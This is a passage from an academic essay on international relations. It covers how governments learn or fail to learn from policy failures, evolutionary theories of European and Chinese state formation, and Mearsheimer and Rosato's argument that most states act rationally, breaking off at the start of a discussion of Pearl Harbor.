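Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that leaders learn too much from a few dramatic events. An event makes the deepest impression on people who lived through it, especially early in their careers, and when it had large consequences for their country. They then remember what happened better than why it happened, so they apply the lesson too widely. A young politician who watched Britain and France make concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938 might conclude that concessions encourage aggression. More accurately, concessions failed with a ruler who wanted war, which is little evidence of how they would work with one who doesn't.

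Levy lists American and British leaders who invoked Munich in very different situations: Truman in Korea, Eden in the Suez crisis, Kennedy in the Cuban missile crisis, Johnson in Vietnam and George H. W. Bush in the Gulf War. Eden's attempt to seize the Suez Canal from Egypt ended in a humiliating withdrawal and soon led to his resignation, while Bush drove Iraq out of Kuwait in a few weeks. The lesson of Munich was a good guide in some of these crises and a terrible one in others, and its popularity seems to have depended little on whether it fit.

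In *Analogies at War* (1992), Yuen Foong Khong studied how such comparisons affected the American decisions of 1965. He argues that analogies helped officials decide what kind of problem Vietnam was, how much was at stake and whether a policy would work. Many of them thought of Korea, where the United States had saved a non-Communist South from an invasion by the Communist North. Korea also seemed to warn against escalating too far, because China had entered that war after American troops advanced toward its border. Consistent with both lessons, Johnson sent large numbers of troops to South Vietnam but increased the pressure on North Vietnam gradually and did not invade it.

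George Ball, the under secretary of state, preferred to compare the American position in Vietnam with that of the French, who had lost their war there at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. With hindsight his comparison was better, since it involved the same country and many of the same enemies. But his colleagues thought France had lost because it was a weak and divided colonial power. Few American officials had also experienced the French defeat as they had experienced Korea.

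Leaders may cite history only to sell decisions they have already made for other reasons, as some surely did in speeches about Munich. Khong answers that officials also used the analogies in private, and that the analogy to Korea helps explain why they chose gradual escalation over more aggressive options. A politician who only wanted to justify a war could have cited Korea in support of any of those options. But Johnson also had domestic reasons to choose a middle course, and it is hard to tell how much the analogy influenced his choice.

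### Why governments don't examine their mistakes

Van Evera agrees with Waltz that competition socializes most states, but he thinks it often does so slowly and sometimes hardly at all, because governments avoid evaluating their own policies. He builds on the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's work on organizations. An honest evaluation threatens the jobs and status of the people in charge, who usually have more power than the people a change would help. Officials also worry that someone will leak a critical study to the press. Most government agencies also lack the pressure that makes private firms examine themselves enough to stay in business.

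In 1917 Germany decided to attack all shipping around Britain, including neutral ships. The navy knew that this would bring the United States into the war, but claimed that Britain would surrender after five months. The claim depended on several weak assumptions, such as that Britain would not protect its merchant ships with convoys. The navy also ignored the possibility that Britain had stockpiled food. Admiral Eduard von Capelle put the military significance of American entry at "zero, zero, zero," and the chancellor never scrutinized the navy's case. In 1919 another admiral still insisted that the campaign would have worked if advocates of peace at home had not undermined it.

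The victors didn't examine their own mistakes much more closely. The British army did not set up a committee to study the lessons of the First World War until 1932. Van Evera says the army did not seriously question its faith in attacking until 1927, when Winston Churchill published figures showing that attackers had lost significantly more men than defenders. French officers and historians did not try to explain why France's 1914 war plan had so badly misjudged how far the German army could advance through Belgium.

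Van Evera thinks policy evaluation works best where universities are numerous and independent and where the policy depends on well-developed science. It works worst on national security, because the government can keep the facts secret. In 1941 Colonel Iwakuro Hideo returned to Japan from a mission to the United States and reported that American industry was vastly superior. The chief of staff burned his report. Japanese cabinet ministers debated war that year without access to figures on their own country's military strength.

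Van Evera probably goes too far when he calls government learning "almost an oxymoron." The German army studied its defeat in detail. In December 1919 Hans von Seeckt, the officer who rebuilt it, set more than 400 officers to work on the tactical lessons of the war. Their conclusions helped produce the fast, flexible methods Germany used to defeat France in 1940. But Seeckt asked how Germany could have fought better, which was far less threatening to the officer corps than asking whether Germany should have fought at all. This fits well with Van Evera's suggestion that governments evaluate their most important policies least.

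A new leader has less reason to protect an old policy. Stein (1994), in *Political learning by doing*, argues that Mikhail Gorbachev came to see Soviet security differently by learning from failure through trial and error, partly because he was not yet committed to a settled view. She thinks neither shifts in the balance of power nor generational change can explain the direction of his policy. If she is right, a leader can learn from failure without his country being occupied. But the Soviet Union broke up a few years later, so what Gorbachev learned did not help it survive.

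### When failure changes a country's policy

Even when many people recognize that a policy has failed, their country may keep it because they can't agree on another. The political scientist Jeffrey Legro therefore separates the collapse of an old idea from the adoption of a new one. A shared idea about foreign policy loses support when a country follows it and gets a bad result. A new idea replaces it only if one prominent alternative is available and seems to work when the country tries it. If critics of the old idea are divided among several alternatives, or the new policy starts badly, the country tends to go back to what it did before.

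Legro used this account in *Whence American Internationalism* (2000) to explain why Americans accepted a permanent role in European security after the Second World War but not after the First. Most had long believed that their country should keep out of European quarrels. In 1917 the United States acted against this belief, and the peace that followed disappointed many Americans, which seemed to confirm that the belief was right. In the 1930s the United States did keep its distance, and Japan and Germany went to war with it anyway, so this time the failure counted against the old belief. Internationalists had an alternative ready, and its first results after 1945 looked good.

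So the same kind of event can have opposite effects, depending on what people expected beforehand. A disaster may discredit a reform for a generation if the government first tried it the year before, even if the reform had nothing to do with the disaster.

A Waltzian would say that the situation had changed. In 1919 no great power was in a position to dominate Europe, while in 1945 the Soviet army occupied half of it. The Soviet presence surely helped keep American troops in Europe. But the Senate approved the United Nations Charter by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945, before most Americans regarded the Soviet Union as an enemy, so fear of the Soviets can't explain the whole change. Jackson and Nexon, in *Whence Causal Mechanisms?*, agree with Legro that the shift can't be understood without Americans' shared beliefs about foreign policy, but they question the mechanisms he uses to explain it.

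### Germany after 1918

Germany had followed an ambitious foreign policy before 1914 and lost a world war, so on Legro's account the old idea should have collapsed, and for some Germans it did. Germans also had an alternative in the policy of Gustav Stresemann, foreign minister from 1923 to 1929, who tried to recover Germany's position by cooperating with the western powers. Germany accepted its western borders in 1925 and joined the League of Nations in 1926, and the last Allied troops left the Rhineland in June 1930, five years early.

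But less than three months later, the Nazi Party won 18 percent of the vote, up from under 3 percent in 1928. The depression had begun, and unemployment, which reached six million in 1932, was much easier to see than the gains from diplomacy. This fits Legro's claim that a new idea needs early success, though the failure was economic and had little to do with Stresemann's judgment of France.

Many Germans also never accepted that the old policy had failed. The army was still on foreign soil when the war ended, and in 1919 Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg told a parliamentary committee that the army had been stabbed in the back. Van Evera reports that the German government paid for hundreds of studies claiming that Germany was innocent of starting the war. When Hermann Kantorowicz disputed the story that Britain had organized an aggressive encirclement of Germany, his colleagues attacked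 him and his work was kept from the public. Legro's theory depends on people seeing that a policy led to a bad result, and a government can hide that from them.

Hitler did learn from the war, if learning means only a change in beliefs. He wrote in *Mein Kampf* that Germany had been wrong to challenge Britain for colonies and trade, and he wanted to conquer farmland in eastern Europe instead. Hunger under the blockade had made many Germans think that their country needed to feed itself. These lessons were about real weaknesses, but they led to a policy far more reckless than the Kaiser's. In 1941 Hitler also repeated Germany's 1917 mistake of underestimating the United States, and declared war on it.

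### Germany and Japan after 1945

Germany and Japan gave up conquest after the Second World War and have not gone back to it. They would look like the strongest cases of learning from defeat if foreign armies had not occupied them and changed their governments by force. The Allies abolished the state of Prussia, disbanded the German army and tried Nazi leaders. In Japan, American officials wrote the first draft of a new constitution in about a week in February 1946, including an article that renounced war. They also barred more than 200,000 people from public life. A country's conduct can change completely when new people run it under foreign supervision, even if nobody has changed their mind.

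The division of Germany shows how much the occupiers mattered. East and West Germans had lived under the same regime and lost the same war. Within eleven years they had armies in opposing alliances, each on the side of its occupiers.

Opinion also changed more slowly than policy. In surveys by American authorities in their zone of Germany between November 1945 and December 1946, an average of 47 percent said that Nazism had been a good idea badly carried out. In 1951, pollsters asked West Germans when in the twentieth century their country had been best off. About 42 percent chose the prewar Nazi years and only 2 percent chose the present. By 1963 around 60 percent chose the present. Total defeat by itself had persuaded far fewer of them, and the economy had boomed in the meantime, which again fits Legro's view that people adopt a new policy for good once it seems to work.

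One way to separate learning from imposed change is to look at what a country does after the pressure stops or reverses. The United States had reversed its pressure by the early 1950s, when it wanted West Germany and Japan to rearm against the Soviet Union and China. West Germany agreed despite large protests and placed its new army under NATO command. American officials pressed Japan for more than 300,000 troops, but Prime Minister Yoshida Shigeru agreed to far fewer, using the American-made constitution as an excuse. Japan has been free to change the article renouncing war since the occupation ended in 1952, but has not done so in more than seventy years. Kishi Nobusuke, who had been in the cabinet that declared war on the United States, became prime minister in 1957 and wanted to revise the constitution, but he couldn't win enough support.

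Germany's conduct after reunification is similar evidence. A 1990 treaty allowed it 370,000 troops, but by the 2010s it had fewer than 200,000, although no occupier was forcing it to stay below the limit. It was also spending well under NATO's target of 2 percent of national income, even though American presidents kept asking it to spend more.

Germany and Japan may simply have had little reason to arm, since American forces protected them. A government that weighed only its interests, with no memory of 1945, might also have saved the money. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Germany created a special fund of 100 billion euros for its armed forces, and Japan announced that it would raise defense spending to 2 percent of national income. Both responded to danger roughly as Waltz would expect. But a state can arm for defense and still have learned not to seek an empire,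 and few politicians in either country have proposed going back to conquest.

Neither Japan nor West Germany had fully faced its past before its policy changed. In 1963 the Japanese education ministry rejected a school history by Ienaga Saburō because it was too critical of Japan's part in the war. West German newspapers accused the historian Fritz Fischer of "national masochism" after he published evidence of German responsibility for the First World War, and the government cut his funding. Van Evera suggests that honest evaluation may be a prerequisite for learning, but these cases suggest that a state can change its conduct without it if the old policy has become impossible and the new one brings peace and rising wages. But a rising standard of living is an unreliable test of foreign policy. American orders for supplies during the Korean War contributed a good deal to Japan's recovery,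 and the same policy might have looked much worse to Japanese voters without that war.

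## Evolutionary theories of how the state system changed

Over several centuries, competition might replace one kind of state with another or change the rules that states follow, even if governments learn little from their own disasters. In 1500 Europe contained kingdoms, city-states, leagues of trading towns, lands ruled by bishops, and the loose Holy Roman Empire, which covered many of the others. By 1900 about two dozen territorial states held nearly all of the continent.

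An evolutionary theory of the state system has to explain how states differed, what favored some over others, and how the favored traits passed to later generations. The last is the hardest to explain because states have no genes.

### War and taxes

The sociologist Charles Tilly summed up his explanation of how national states formed as "War made the state, and the state made war." A ruler who wanted to fight needed soldiers, and to pay them he needed officials who could count people and land. The officials usually stayed after the war, so he could raise more money for the next one. As siege guns and the forts that could withstand them grew more expensive, rulers who couldn't keep up lost land to those who could. In an essay that likens state-making to organized crime, Tilly writes that rulers did not make war and extract resources in order to create national states.

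Rulers paid for war in different ways. According to *Millennium of European State Formation*, Siep Stuurman's review of Tilly's 1990 book, territorial monarchies usually relied mainly on coercion and city-states on capital. The form that eventually prevailed was a territorial state that combined the two, ruling cities and using their wealth productively instead of exploiting them. Duck of Minerva (2013), a blog on world politics, therefore argues that the common summary of Tilly as "more war, more state" fits his early work but not the 1990 book. Tilly did not think the outcome was inevitable. In *The Long Run of European State Formation* he wrote that in 1490 empires still claimed most of Europe and federations remained viable in parts of it.

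Tilly's best-known evidence is his count of Europe's independent political units. Theopolis Institute's *State-formation* (2011) repeats his early version, which has five hundred units in 1500 and twenty-something four centuries later. According to *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023), he later put the number at two hundred in 1500 and as few as twenty-five in 1918.

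The timing of this fall fits poorly with a theory of steady selection. The data that Cederman and colleagues use list 263 states in 1490 and 215 in 1790, so the number fell by less than a fifth over three centuries of expensive warfare. Much of the rest of the fall came suddenly. In 1803, under French pressure, the larger German states absorbed more than a hundred smaller ones, mostly church lands and free cities, and by 1815 the new German Confederation had only 39 members. Many of the small states had lasted for centuries beside much larger neighbors, so it is unlikely that they all disappeared because they had suddenly become imprudent.

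### Kings, leagues and city-states

The political scientist Hendrik Spruyt thought war alone could not explain why territorial states won, since some of their rivals were rich and fought well. In *The Sovereign State and Its Competitors* (1994), he starts with the growth of trade after about 1000, which gave towns money and led them into different alliances. French kings allied with towns against the nobles and slowly built a sovereign state. German emperors left much of their power to princes, so northern trading towns formed a league, the Hansa, for protection. Italian towns were strong enough to become states on their own.

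These forms then competed. A king with final authority inside clear borders could standardize coins and measures and make his subjects keep the treaties he signed. The Hansa struggled to do any of this. Abramson, in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), notes that it could at most expel a town that refused to pay its share, and could not make all its members join its war against Denmark in the 1360s. A league of Swabian towns lost a battle in 1388 partly because its forty or so commissioners had to consent to tactical maneuvers.

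Spruyt thinks sovereign states also spread because rulers copied them, because people left less successful organizations, and because states preferred to deal with others that had borders and someone who could make binding promises. City-states met this last requirement, which helps explain why Venice lasted until 1797, more than a century after the Hansa's last assembly. Survival thus depended partly on recognition by other states, much as in the sociologists' account of why states conform.

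Acharya and Lee's *Economic Foundations of the Territorial State System* (2018) explains borders without selection. It models the state system as a cartel of self-interested, forward-looking rulers. If two princes both want the taxes of a border village, each may have to offer it better terms. If they agree on who owns it, the owner can tax it more. Clear borders could therefore have spread because rulers calculated well, because states without such borders did badly, or both, and we can't tell which from a map of the result.

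### From enemies to rivals

Some evolutionary theories concern how states treat one another more than how they are organized. In *Social Theory of International Politics* (1999), Wendt distinguishes systems in which states regard each other as enemies, as rivals who accept each other's right to exist, or as friends. He separates natural selection, which eliminates ill-suited states, from cultural selection, which he equates with Waltz's socialization.

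Wendt thinks natural selection may explain how a world of enemies arose. If even a few early polities were aggressive, the peaceful ones had to fight back or disappear. He cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political units in 1000 BC, compared with about 200 today. The fall is enormous, but over 3,000 years it averages a net loss of only about 0.27 percent a year. The estimate also doesn't separate units lost through conquest from those lost through marriage, voluntary union or migration.

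Wendt thinks natural selection has played only a marginal role since the Peace of Westphalia in 1648, because states have rarely died since then. He argues that weak states survive among strong ones because of the institution of sovereignty, under which states recognize one another's right to exist. His date looks too early, since Abramson finds no sign that the peace quickly changed which types of states survived, and the small German states disappeared more than 150 years after it.

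In Wendt's account of cultural selection, states also learn who they are from how others treat them. He imagines two states that meet with no shared understanding. Suppose one sends warships to protect its merchants. The other takes them for a threat and fortifies its harbor, and the first takes the forts as proof of hostility. Each has now taught the other to be an enemy. Each is right that the other is now hostile, but neither has learned that its own precautions helped make it so. A stronger state can also impose its view of the relationship on a weaker one. Wendt quotes the political scientist Karl Deutsch's description of power as "the ability to afford not to learn," which suggests that the most influential states may have the least need to correct their mistakes.

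Shiping Tang, in a 2010 article and his 2013 book *The Social Evolution of International Politics*, uses evolution to reconcile offensive and defensive realism. He thinks each theory is right about a different period. When the world was full of small, weak states, conquest often benefited the conqueror, and states that did not expand risked being conquered. But every successful conquest removed an easy target and created a larger state. Conquest became harder, more aggressors failed and suffered for it, and governments gradually learned that it was usually a mistake. Later they made rules against it. In Tang's view, this process had ended the conditions that offensive realism describes by about the end of the Second World War, and states that mainly defended themselves could do well.

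The theory is attractive because it explains how conquest could be prudent for an ancient kingdom and foolish for a modern one. It also implies that a government can be imprudent just by keeping habits that once worked. But the growing size of states can't explain why conquest declined after 1945. Cederman and colleagues find that Europe became more fragmented after the First World War, and by 2003 was about as fragmented as in the early seventeenth century. Tang also includes learning and rules, which might explain the decline but depend less on selection than his first step does. His forecast also conflicts with Rendall's theory, in which competition keeps favoring expansionist great powers.

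### Conquest on a computer

Because history cannot be rerun, Lars-Erik Cederman simulated state systems many times in *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997). The states on his grid were either predators, which attacked weaker neighbors, or prey, which fought only in self-defense. Fierce competition could lead to either a balance of power or one state dominating the whole grid.

His 2003 article *Modeling the Size of Wars* simulated about 200 states on a 50-by-50 grid. Each state divided its resources among its borders, partly according to how strong each neighbor was. A state attacked when it had roughly a three-to-one advantage on one border, and a state under attack fought back until one side won or the fighting ended in a draw. The winner absorbed the losing province and taxed it, though it collected less from provinces farther from its capital. Technology gradually improved, which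 let capitals collect more from distant provinces.

Most wars in the simulation were small and a few were enormous, in proportions similar to those of real wars. This pattern depended on technological change and on states becoming more willing to fight when there was already a war nearby. Large states emerged from small ones even though every state followed the same simple strategy throughout and none made better decisions than the others.

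A simpler example shows how much luck can contribute. Two equally well-governed states hold five provinces each. Every war transfers one province, and each state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the ten provinces. Each state is equally likely to win the first war, but the winner then has about a 75 percent chance of eventually taking all ten provinces. If it also wins the second war, the chance rises to 91 percent.

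Cederman has also simulated changes in the rules between states. In a 2001 model, democracies that cooperated only with each other could spread in hostile surroundings if they could recognize one another, form alliances and defend fellow democracies under attack. Cooperating with everyone would have left them open to exploitation.

The theories disagree about how traits are passed on, and so about how much states have to understand:

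| Theory | What varies | What selects | How traits are passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilly | Ways of raising money and soldiers | War | Armies and tax offices outlast the wars that created them |
| Spruyt | Sovereign states, leagues and city-states | Trade, war and recognition by other states | Copying, and people leaving weaker organizations |
| Tang | Seeking conquest or only defense | Conquest at first, later its failure | Learning and shared rules |
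| Wendt | Seeing others as enemies, rivals or friends | Elimination at first, later material success and prestige | Imitation and repeated interaction |
| Cederman (2003) | Size, location and resources | Stronger neighbors | The same fixed strategy for every state |

### Small states that lasted

To test the claim that expensive warfare favored large states, Abramson mapped every European state from 1100 to 1790. He counted a territory as a state if no foreign army occupied it, it could collect taxes, and it had its own executive. This definition includes many towns and principalities that nominally owed allegiance to the Holy Roman Emperor.

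The average size of a state more than doubled between 1400 and 1790, from about 33,000 to 71,000 square kilometers, because of a few giants such as Russia. The median state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometers in 1100 to about 290 in 1790, slightly smaller than modern Malta. Larger states were more likely to disappear. Among states that had lasted a century, one at the 75th percentile of size was roughly a third less likely to survive the next period than one at the 25th. This link between size and survival did not change noticeably during the centuries when guns and professional armies were supposed to make small states unviable.

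Abramson's explanation is that small states could be rich. In the fifteenth century Venice's revenue was 60 percent greater than France's, and before the age of mass conscription a rich city could hire the soldiers it lacked. He therefore expected towns to produce political fragmentation. But independence might also help towns grow. To isolate the effect of towns, he used changes in climate that made land better or worse for growing wheat and so affected how many townspeople it could feed. He assumed that these changes affected the number of states only through the towns. In most of his estimates, doubling the urban population of a square 100 kilometers on a side added about 0.4 to 0.9 of a state.

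Some of the small states were created by inheritance rather than by merchants. The German county of Nassau split in 1255 when its ruler's two sons divided it between them, and one half split into three in 1303. Such divisions kept producing small states regardless of how well those states competed. This is the same problem that a steady supply of careless new states poses for Waltz's theory.

Cederman and colleagues answer that a count of typical states gives too much weight to tiny ones. They measure how likely it is that two randomly chosen places in Europe belong to the same state. If sᵢ is state i's share of the land, this probability is

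C = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, and passed 0.3 during the Napoleonic Wars.

Both findings can be right. Suppose a kingdom holds half of a region and fifty small states hold 1 percent each, so C is about 0.26. The kingdom conquers ten of them, and each of the other forty then splits in two. The number of states rises from 51 to 81 and the typical state is half as big, but C rises to about 0.36 because the kingdom now holds 60 percent of the land. Abramson describes what most states were like, while Cederman and colleagues describe where most of the land went. Waltz's theory is about great powers, so Cederman and colleagues' finding is more relevant to it. But the survival of so many small states is evidence that very different kinds of states could withstand competition.

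Cederman and colleagues also matched border changes to 346 wars between states. Larger states gained far more land in wartime than in peacetime. When the researchers analyzed pairs of states, they found that a state that had gained land in earlier wars tended to gain more in later ones. In a cruder analysis of single countries, this effect became too small to distinguish from zero once they allowed for lasting differences between countries. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, but less likely to in peacetime. Kingdoms could merge through marriage and inheritance, and even France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war between 1490 and 1790.

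So war helped large states grow. But a state can also keep growing because it was already big, because it was well located, or because it won an early war by luck, as in the example of the ten provinces.

### Why Qin unified China

War unified China into one state in 221 BC but never unified Europe, which suggests that war does not reliably produce fewer and larger states. The political scientist Victoria Tin-bor Hui compares the two in *War and State Formation in Ancient China and Early Modern Europe* (2005). Both had many competing states, changing alliances and frequent wars. She argues that in every such system, forces such as balancing by other states and the cost of expansion restrain a rising power, but some strategies can overcome them.

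Qin, a state on China's western edge, was an unlikely winner. From 356 BC its minister Shang Yang registered households, gave farmers land in return for taxes and military service, and promoted soldiers for killing enemies. Qin could then raise huge armies without depending on nobles or moneylenders. Its rulers also bribed foreign ministers, broke promises and turned its rivals against one another. Hui contrasts these reforms with the methods of European kings, who hired mercenaries, borrowed heavily and sold government offices. These methods helped them fight the current war but left them weaker in the next one.

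Her comparison undermines any theory in which war always strengthens the states that fight. European rulers fought constantly and often responded to the demands of war in ways that weakened their own governments. She also gives decisions a larger role than Tilly does. Shang Yang had served in Wei, one of Qin's rivals, before he went to Qin. According to the traditional account, Wei's dying chief minister advised the king either to employ Shang Yang or to kill him, and the king did neither. In 260 BC another rival, Zhao, lost an entire army after replacing a cautious general with a rash one, reportedly after Qin's agents spread rumors. Both states suffered for these mistakes, as Waltz would expect.

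But it is hard to know how much of the difference between China and Europe came from such choices. Europe also had more mountains and seas, and Britain could finance one coalition after another from behind the English Channel. When revolutionary France finally raised a mass army, it came close to dominating the continent, which supports Hui's argument, but France still lost.

Other comparisons suggest that war has no single effect. Dincecco and Wang (2017), in *Violent Conflict and Political Development over the Long Run*, point out that war was very common in both China and Europe, but representative government flourished only in Europe. Cederman and colleagues cite work by Huang and Kang, who find that in East Asia during the first millennium AD, states formed through emulation and learning rather than military competition.

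China's unification also removed the pressure that was supposed to keep states prudent. After 221 BC, Qin had no rival left that was strong enough to punish its mistakes. It had won the competition without the skills to govern what it conquered, and its harsh laws and demands for forced labor helped provoke rebellions that destroyed it within fifteen years.

### Strong institutions and poor judgment

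A state with better institutions can win even if it makes worse decisions. Suppose a well-organized state wins 80 percent of the wars it chooses wisely and 60 percent of those it chooses badly, while a poorly organized state wins 50 and 30 percent. A government with good judgment chooses wisely seven times in ten, and one with poor judgment three times in ten. The well-organized state with poor judgment wins 66 percent of its wars, and the poorly organized state with good judgment wins 44 percent. War would then spread poor judgment along with good organization.

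Once every state in this example is well organized, governments with good judgment still win more of their wars than the others do (74 percent against 66 percent), so selection could then start to favor judgment. But judgment would also have to last, and it is much less durable than institutions such as a tax office. Frederick the Great left Prussia a full treasury and a famous army when he died in 1786. Twenty years later his great-nephew went to war with Napoleon with little help from anyone but Russia, whose army had not yet arrived, and suffered a crushing defeat.

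Stronger institutions can even make bad decisions more expensive. A weaker government would have had to stay out of the American War of Independence, but the French monarchy could borrow enough to help the colonies win, and the debt helped bankrupt it within a few years of the peace.

Some institutions might improve governments' decisions. A parliament that has to approve taxes can refuse to fund a king's risky war, and lenders who doubt that he will win can charge him higher interest. Competition could make governments reason better if it reliably spread such checks, but Dincecco and Wang's comparison suggests that war doesn't reliably produce them, and Qin conquered its rivals without any.

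Cederman and colleagues find that large states that started wars between 1490 and 1790 generally gained territory, which is the best evidence that rulers chose their wars well. These rulers may have been good at judging which wars they could win, or their states may have been big enough to win most wars anyway. Measuring success by territory also ignores what a state lost in winning or keeping it. Prussia's seizure of Silesia from Austria in 1740 counts as a success in such data, but Austria's wish to recover the province helped cause the Seven Years' War, which Prussia barely survived.

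## Mearsheimer and Rosato's claim that most states are rational

In *How States Think* (2023), Mearsheimer and Rosato argue that most states are rational most of the time, including several that chose wars that ruined them. If they are right, the careful conduct that competition is supposed to produce may already be common, even though selection, imitation and learning all seem slow or unreliable.

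Mearsheimer used to judge states more strictly. Quillette's *Mearsheimer rigor or reaction* (2023) quotes his view that Germany was "foolish" not to invade France in 1905, when Japan had just defeated France's ally Russia. He claimed that such behavior "invariably has negative consequences" and that great powers should always act like good offensive realists. In the new book, a government that follows another theory still counts as rational if the theory is credible and the government deliberates.

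### Theories instead of probabilities

Economists usually call a choice rational if it maximizes expected utility. For each option, a decision maker lists the possible outcomes, gives each one a probability p and a value u, and adds up the products:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …

The best option is the one with the highest total. Law & Liberty's *Adding Aristotle to Foreign Policy* quotes Mearsheimer and Rosato calling this the "canonical definition of strategic rationality" and saying that political psychologists treat departures from it as bias. A government has to be coherent to use the formula.

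Mearsheimer and Rosato reject expected utility maximization mainly because governments lack the information to use it. An insurance company knows roughly how many houses burn down each year, but a government trying to predict whether a rival will fight over an island may have no comparable case. Suppose a state would gain 100 units of value from winning a war and lose 50 from defeat. It should fight if its chance of winning is above one in three. If its generals' estimates range from 20 to 60 percent, it can't use the formula to decide. According to Gluck's critical review, *What Makes a State Rational?* (2023), Mearsheimer and Rosato also think the formula leaves out the reasoning leaders use to make sense of the world.

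Gluck answers that international politics is uncertain but not random. The United States does better to guard against terrorists than to practice for a British landing in Massachusetts, because a terrorist attack is more likely. Leaders have to judge likelihoods even when they have a theory. A leader who believes that threatened states tend to form coalitions still has to estimate, before he attacks, how likely a coalition is to form against him in time.

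Rational-choice theorists also have a reply to the complaint about missing data. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility with some set of personal probabilities. These probabilities are degrees of belief, so people can hold them without a record of past wars. But Savage thought his method suited only "small worlds," in which a person can think through all the relevant consequences beforehand, and a world war hardly fits that description. The debate continued in a 2024 symposium on the book in *Critical Review*, which included the political scientist Andrew Kydd's *Realism and Rational Choice*.

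In the GLG interview *John Mearsheimer and Sebastian Rosato Discuss “How States Think”*, Rosato says a credible theory needs realistic assumptions, a logically consistent account of how one thing causes another, and substantial evidence. Aaron MacLean's review *Realism meets reality* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2023) describes which theories Mearsheimer and Rosato consider credible. These include the main kinds of realism and three liberal theories: that democracies don't fight each other, that trade discourages war, and that international institutions help states cooperate. They also include social constructivist theories, which explain international politics through shared ideas. The two reject racial theories and some theories that respected scholars hold today, such as neoclassical realism, which combines international pressures with domestic causes.

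Mearsheimer and Rosato want theories to rest on realistic assumptions, which puts them at odds with Friedman, who defended unrealistic ones. The Mises Institute's *Friday Philosophy* gives the usual objection to his view, that a theory which starts from a false description of the world is unlikely to explain it well. Mearsheimer and Rosato also differ from Waltz on this point, because his argument from selection holds whatever leaders are thinking.

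### Debate and a decision

Several people usually make a state's foreign policy, and they may hold different theories. Mearsheimer and Rosato call the state rational only if these people deliberate, which means they have a vigorous and uninhibited debate and then make a decision. Gluck describes three ways this can happen: the policymakers agree from the start and have nothing to debate, they disagree and then persuade one another, or they go on disagreeing until someone with final authority chooses. Silencing, coercion, lying and withholding information all undermine deliberation.

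Giving one person the final say keeps a cabinet from returning to the same options without deciding, but it doesn't make the state coherent over time. A president could follow a liberal theory this year and a realist one next year, and both decisions could meet Mearsheimer and Rosato's standard for rationality.

Mearsheimer and Rosato also require a rational state to put its survival ahead of its other goals, which it may rank as it likes. They find one exception, Nazi Germany's refusal to surrender when defeat was certain. MacLean replies that Hitler's regime could not have remained the same regime without its project of domination, so fighting on made some sense for the regime even though it ruined the country. Zachary Yost, who reviewed the book for the Independent Institute, points to states that gave up their independence. Czechoslovakia's president yielded to German threats in 1939,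 and the Republic of Texas joined the United States willingly, which does not seem irrational.

Mearsheimer and Rosato do not judge whether a decision was rational by how it turned out. Mearsheimer compares a rational policy that fails to marrying someone who seems to be a fine person but later changes in a way nobody could have foreseen. The marriage is a disaster, but the decision to marry was sound. He is right that people often call a policy irrational only because it failed. But a failure can also reveal that someone ignored a warning, so a researcher who sets outcomes aside has to look closely at what the leaders knew.

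### Fourteen decisions

Mearsheimer and Rosato examine ten decisions that others have often called irrational and conclude that all ten were rational. They then describe four other decisions that they think were not rational.

| Verdict | Grand strategy | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Germany's policy toward France, Russia and Britain before 1914; Japan's toward the Soviet Union before the Second World War; France's toward Nazi Germany; American expansion of NATO; American pursuit of liberal hegemony after the Cold War | Germany in July 1914; Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union, 1941; Pearl Harbor, 1941; the American settlement of the Cuban missile crisis, 1962; the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia, 1968 |
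| Nonrational | Germany's naval buildup before 1914; Britain's "no liability" policy in the 1930s | The American-backed invasion of Cuba, 1961; the American invasion of Iraq, 2003 |

Mearsheimer and Rosato's verdict on NATO expansion depends very little on whether the policy was wise. American officials debated expansion openly, some on realist grounds and others on liberal ones, until President Clinton decided to expand. Mearsheimer condemned the policy. He says in the GLG interview that policymakers pay remarkably little attention to domestic politics because they assume they can sell their policy to the public afterward. That is hard to reconcile with Waltz's account of Clinton promoting expansion to win votes.

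"No liability" was Britain's decision not to prepare an army to fight on the European continent. In December 1937 the cabinet accepted a defense review that ranked helping allies last among the army's tasks, after protecting Britain, its trade routes and its colonies. The cabinet reversed the decision in early 1939, leaving little time to train and equip a large army before the war.

In *Thinking Like a State* (2023), Mearsheimer and Rosato debate this case and several others with Keren Yarhi-Milo, a political scientist who had reviewed their book in *Foreign Affairs*, where the exchange also appeared. Mearsheimer and Rosato say that Britain appeased Hitler at Munich in 1938 because it had already, and irrationally, gutted its army. If so, the number of irrational decisions depends on where one decision ends and the next begins. Munich could be a sensible choice by a country that wasn't ready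 to fight, or part of one long mistake.

Mearsheimer and Rosato have two complaints about the decision to invade Iraq. One is that the Bush administration relied on theories that the evidence had already discredited, namely that an outside power can impose democracy by force and that one country's change of government will spread to its neighbors. The other is that Vice President Dick Cheney and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld shut down debate. They refused to discuss seriously what would happen after Baghdad fell, and they pressed the intelligence agencies to support their views.

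Yarhi-Milo answers that the administration had a clear theory (that a preventive war would stop Iraq from getting nuclear weapons) and that officials did argue. Rumsfeld and General Eric Shinseki, the army's chief of staff, disagreed about how many troops the invasion needed. In February 2003 Shinseki told a Senate committee that occupying Iraq might take several hundred thousand soldiers, and Rumsfeld's deputy publicly dismissed the figure two days later. Both accounts can be true, because officials seem to have debated how to invade more freely than what to do afterward. Whether the decision counts as rational therefore depends partly on which of those two questions one is judging.

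The historian Geoffrey Roberts (2023) agrees that supporters of the war shut down discussion, but he considers this normal in contested decisions, and rational for people who believed strongly in their cause. If it is normal, many more decisions should fail a strict version of the test than Mearsheimer and Rosato say.

### Pearl Harbor

Japan's decision to attack the United States in December 1941 is a good test of both requirements. Carnegie Council's *Japan 1941* (2013), the record of an event about the decision, says it is regarded as "reckless to the point of suicidal" because American industry was ten times as large as Japan's.

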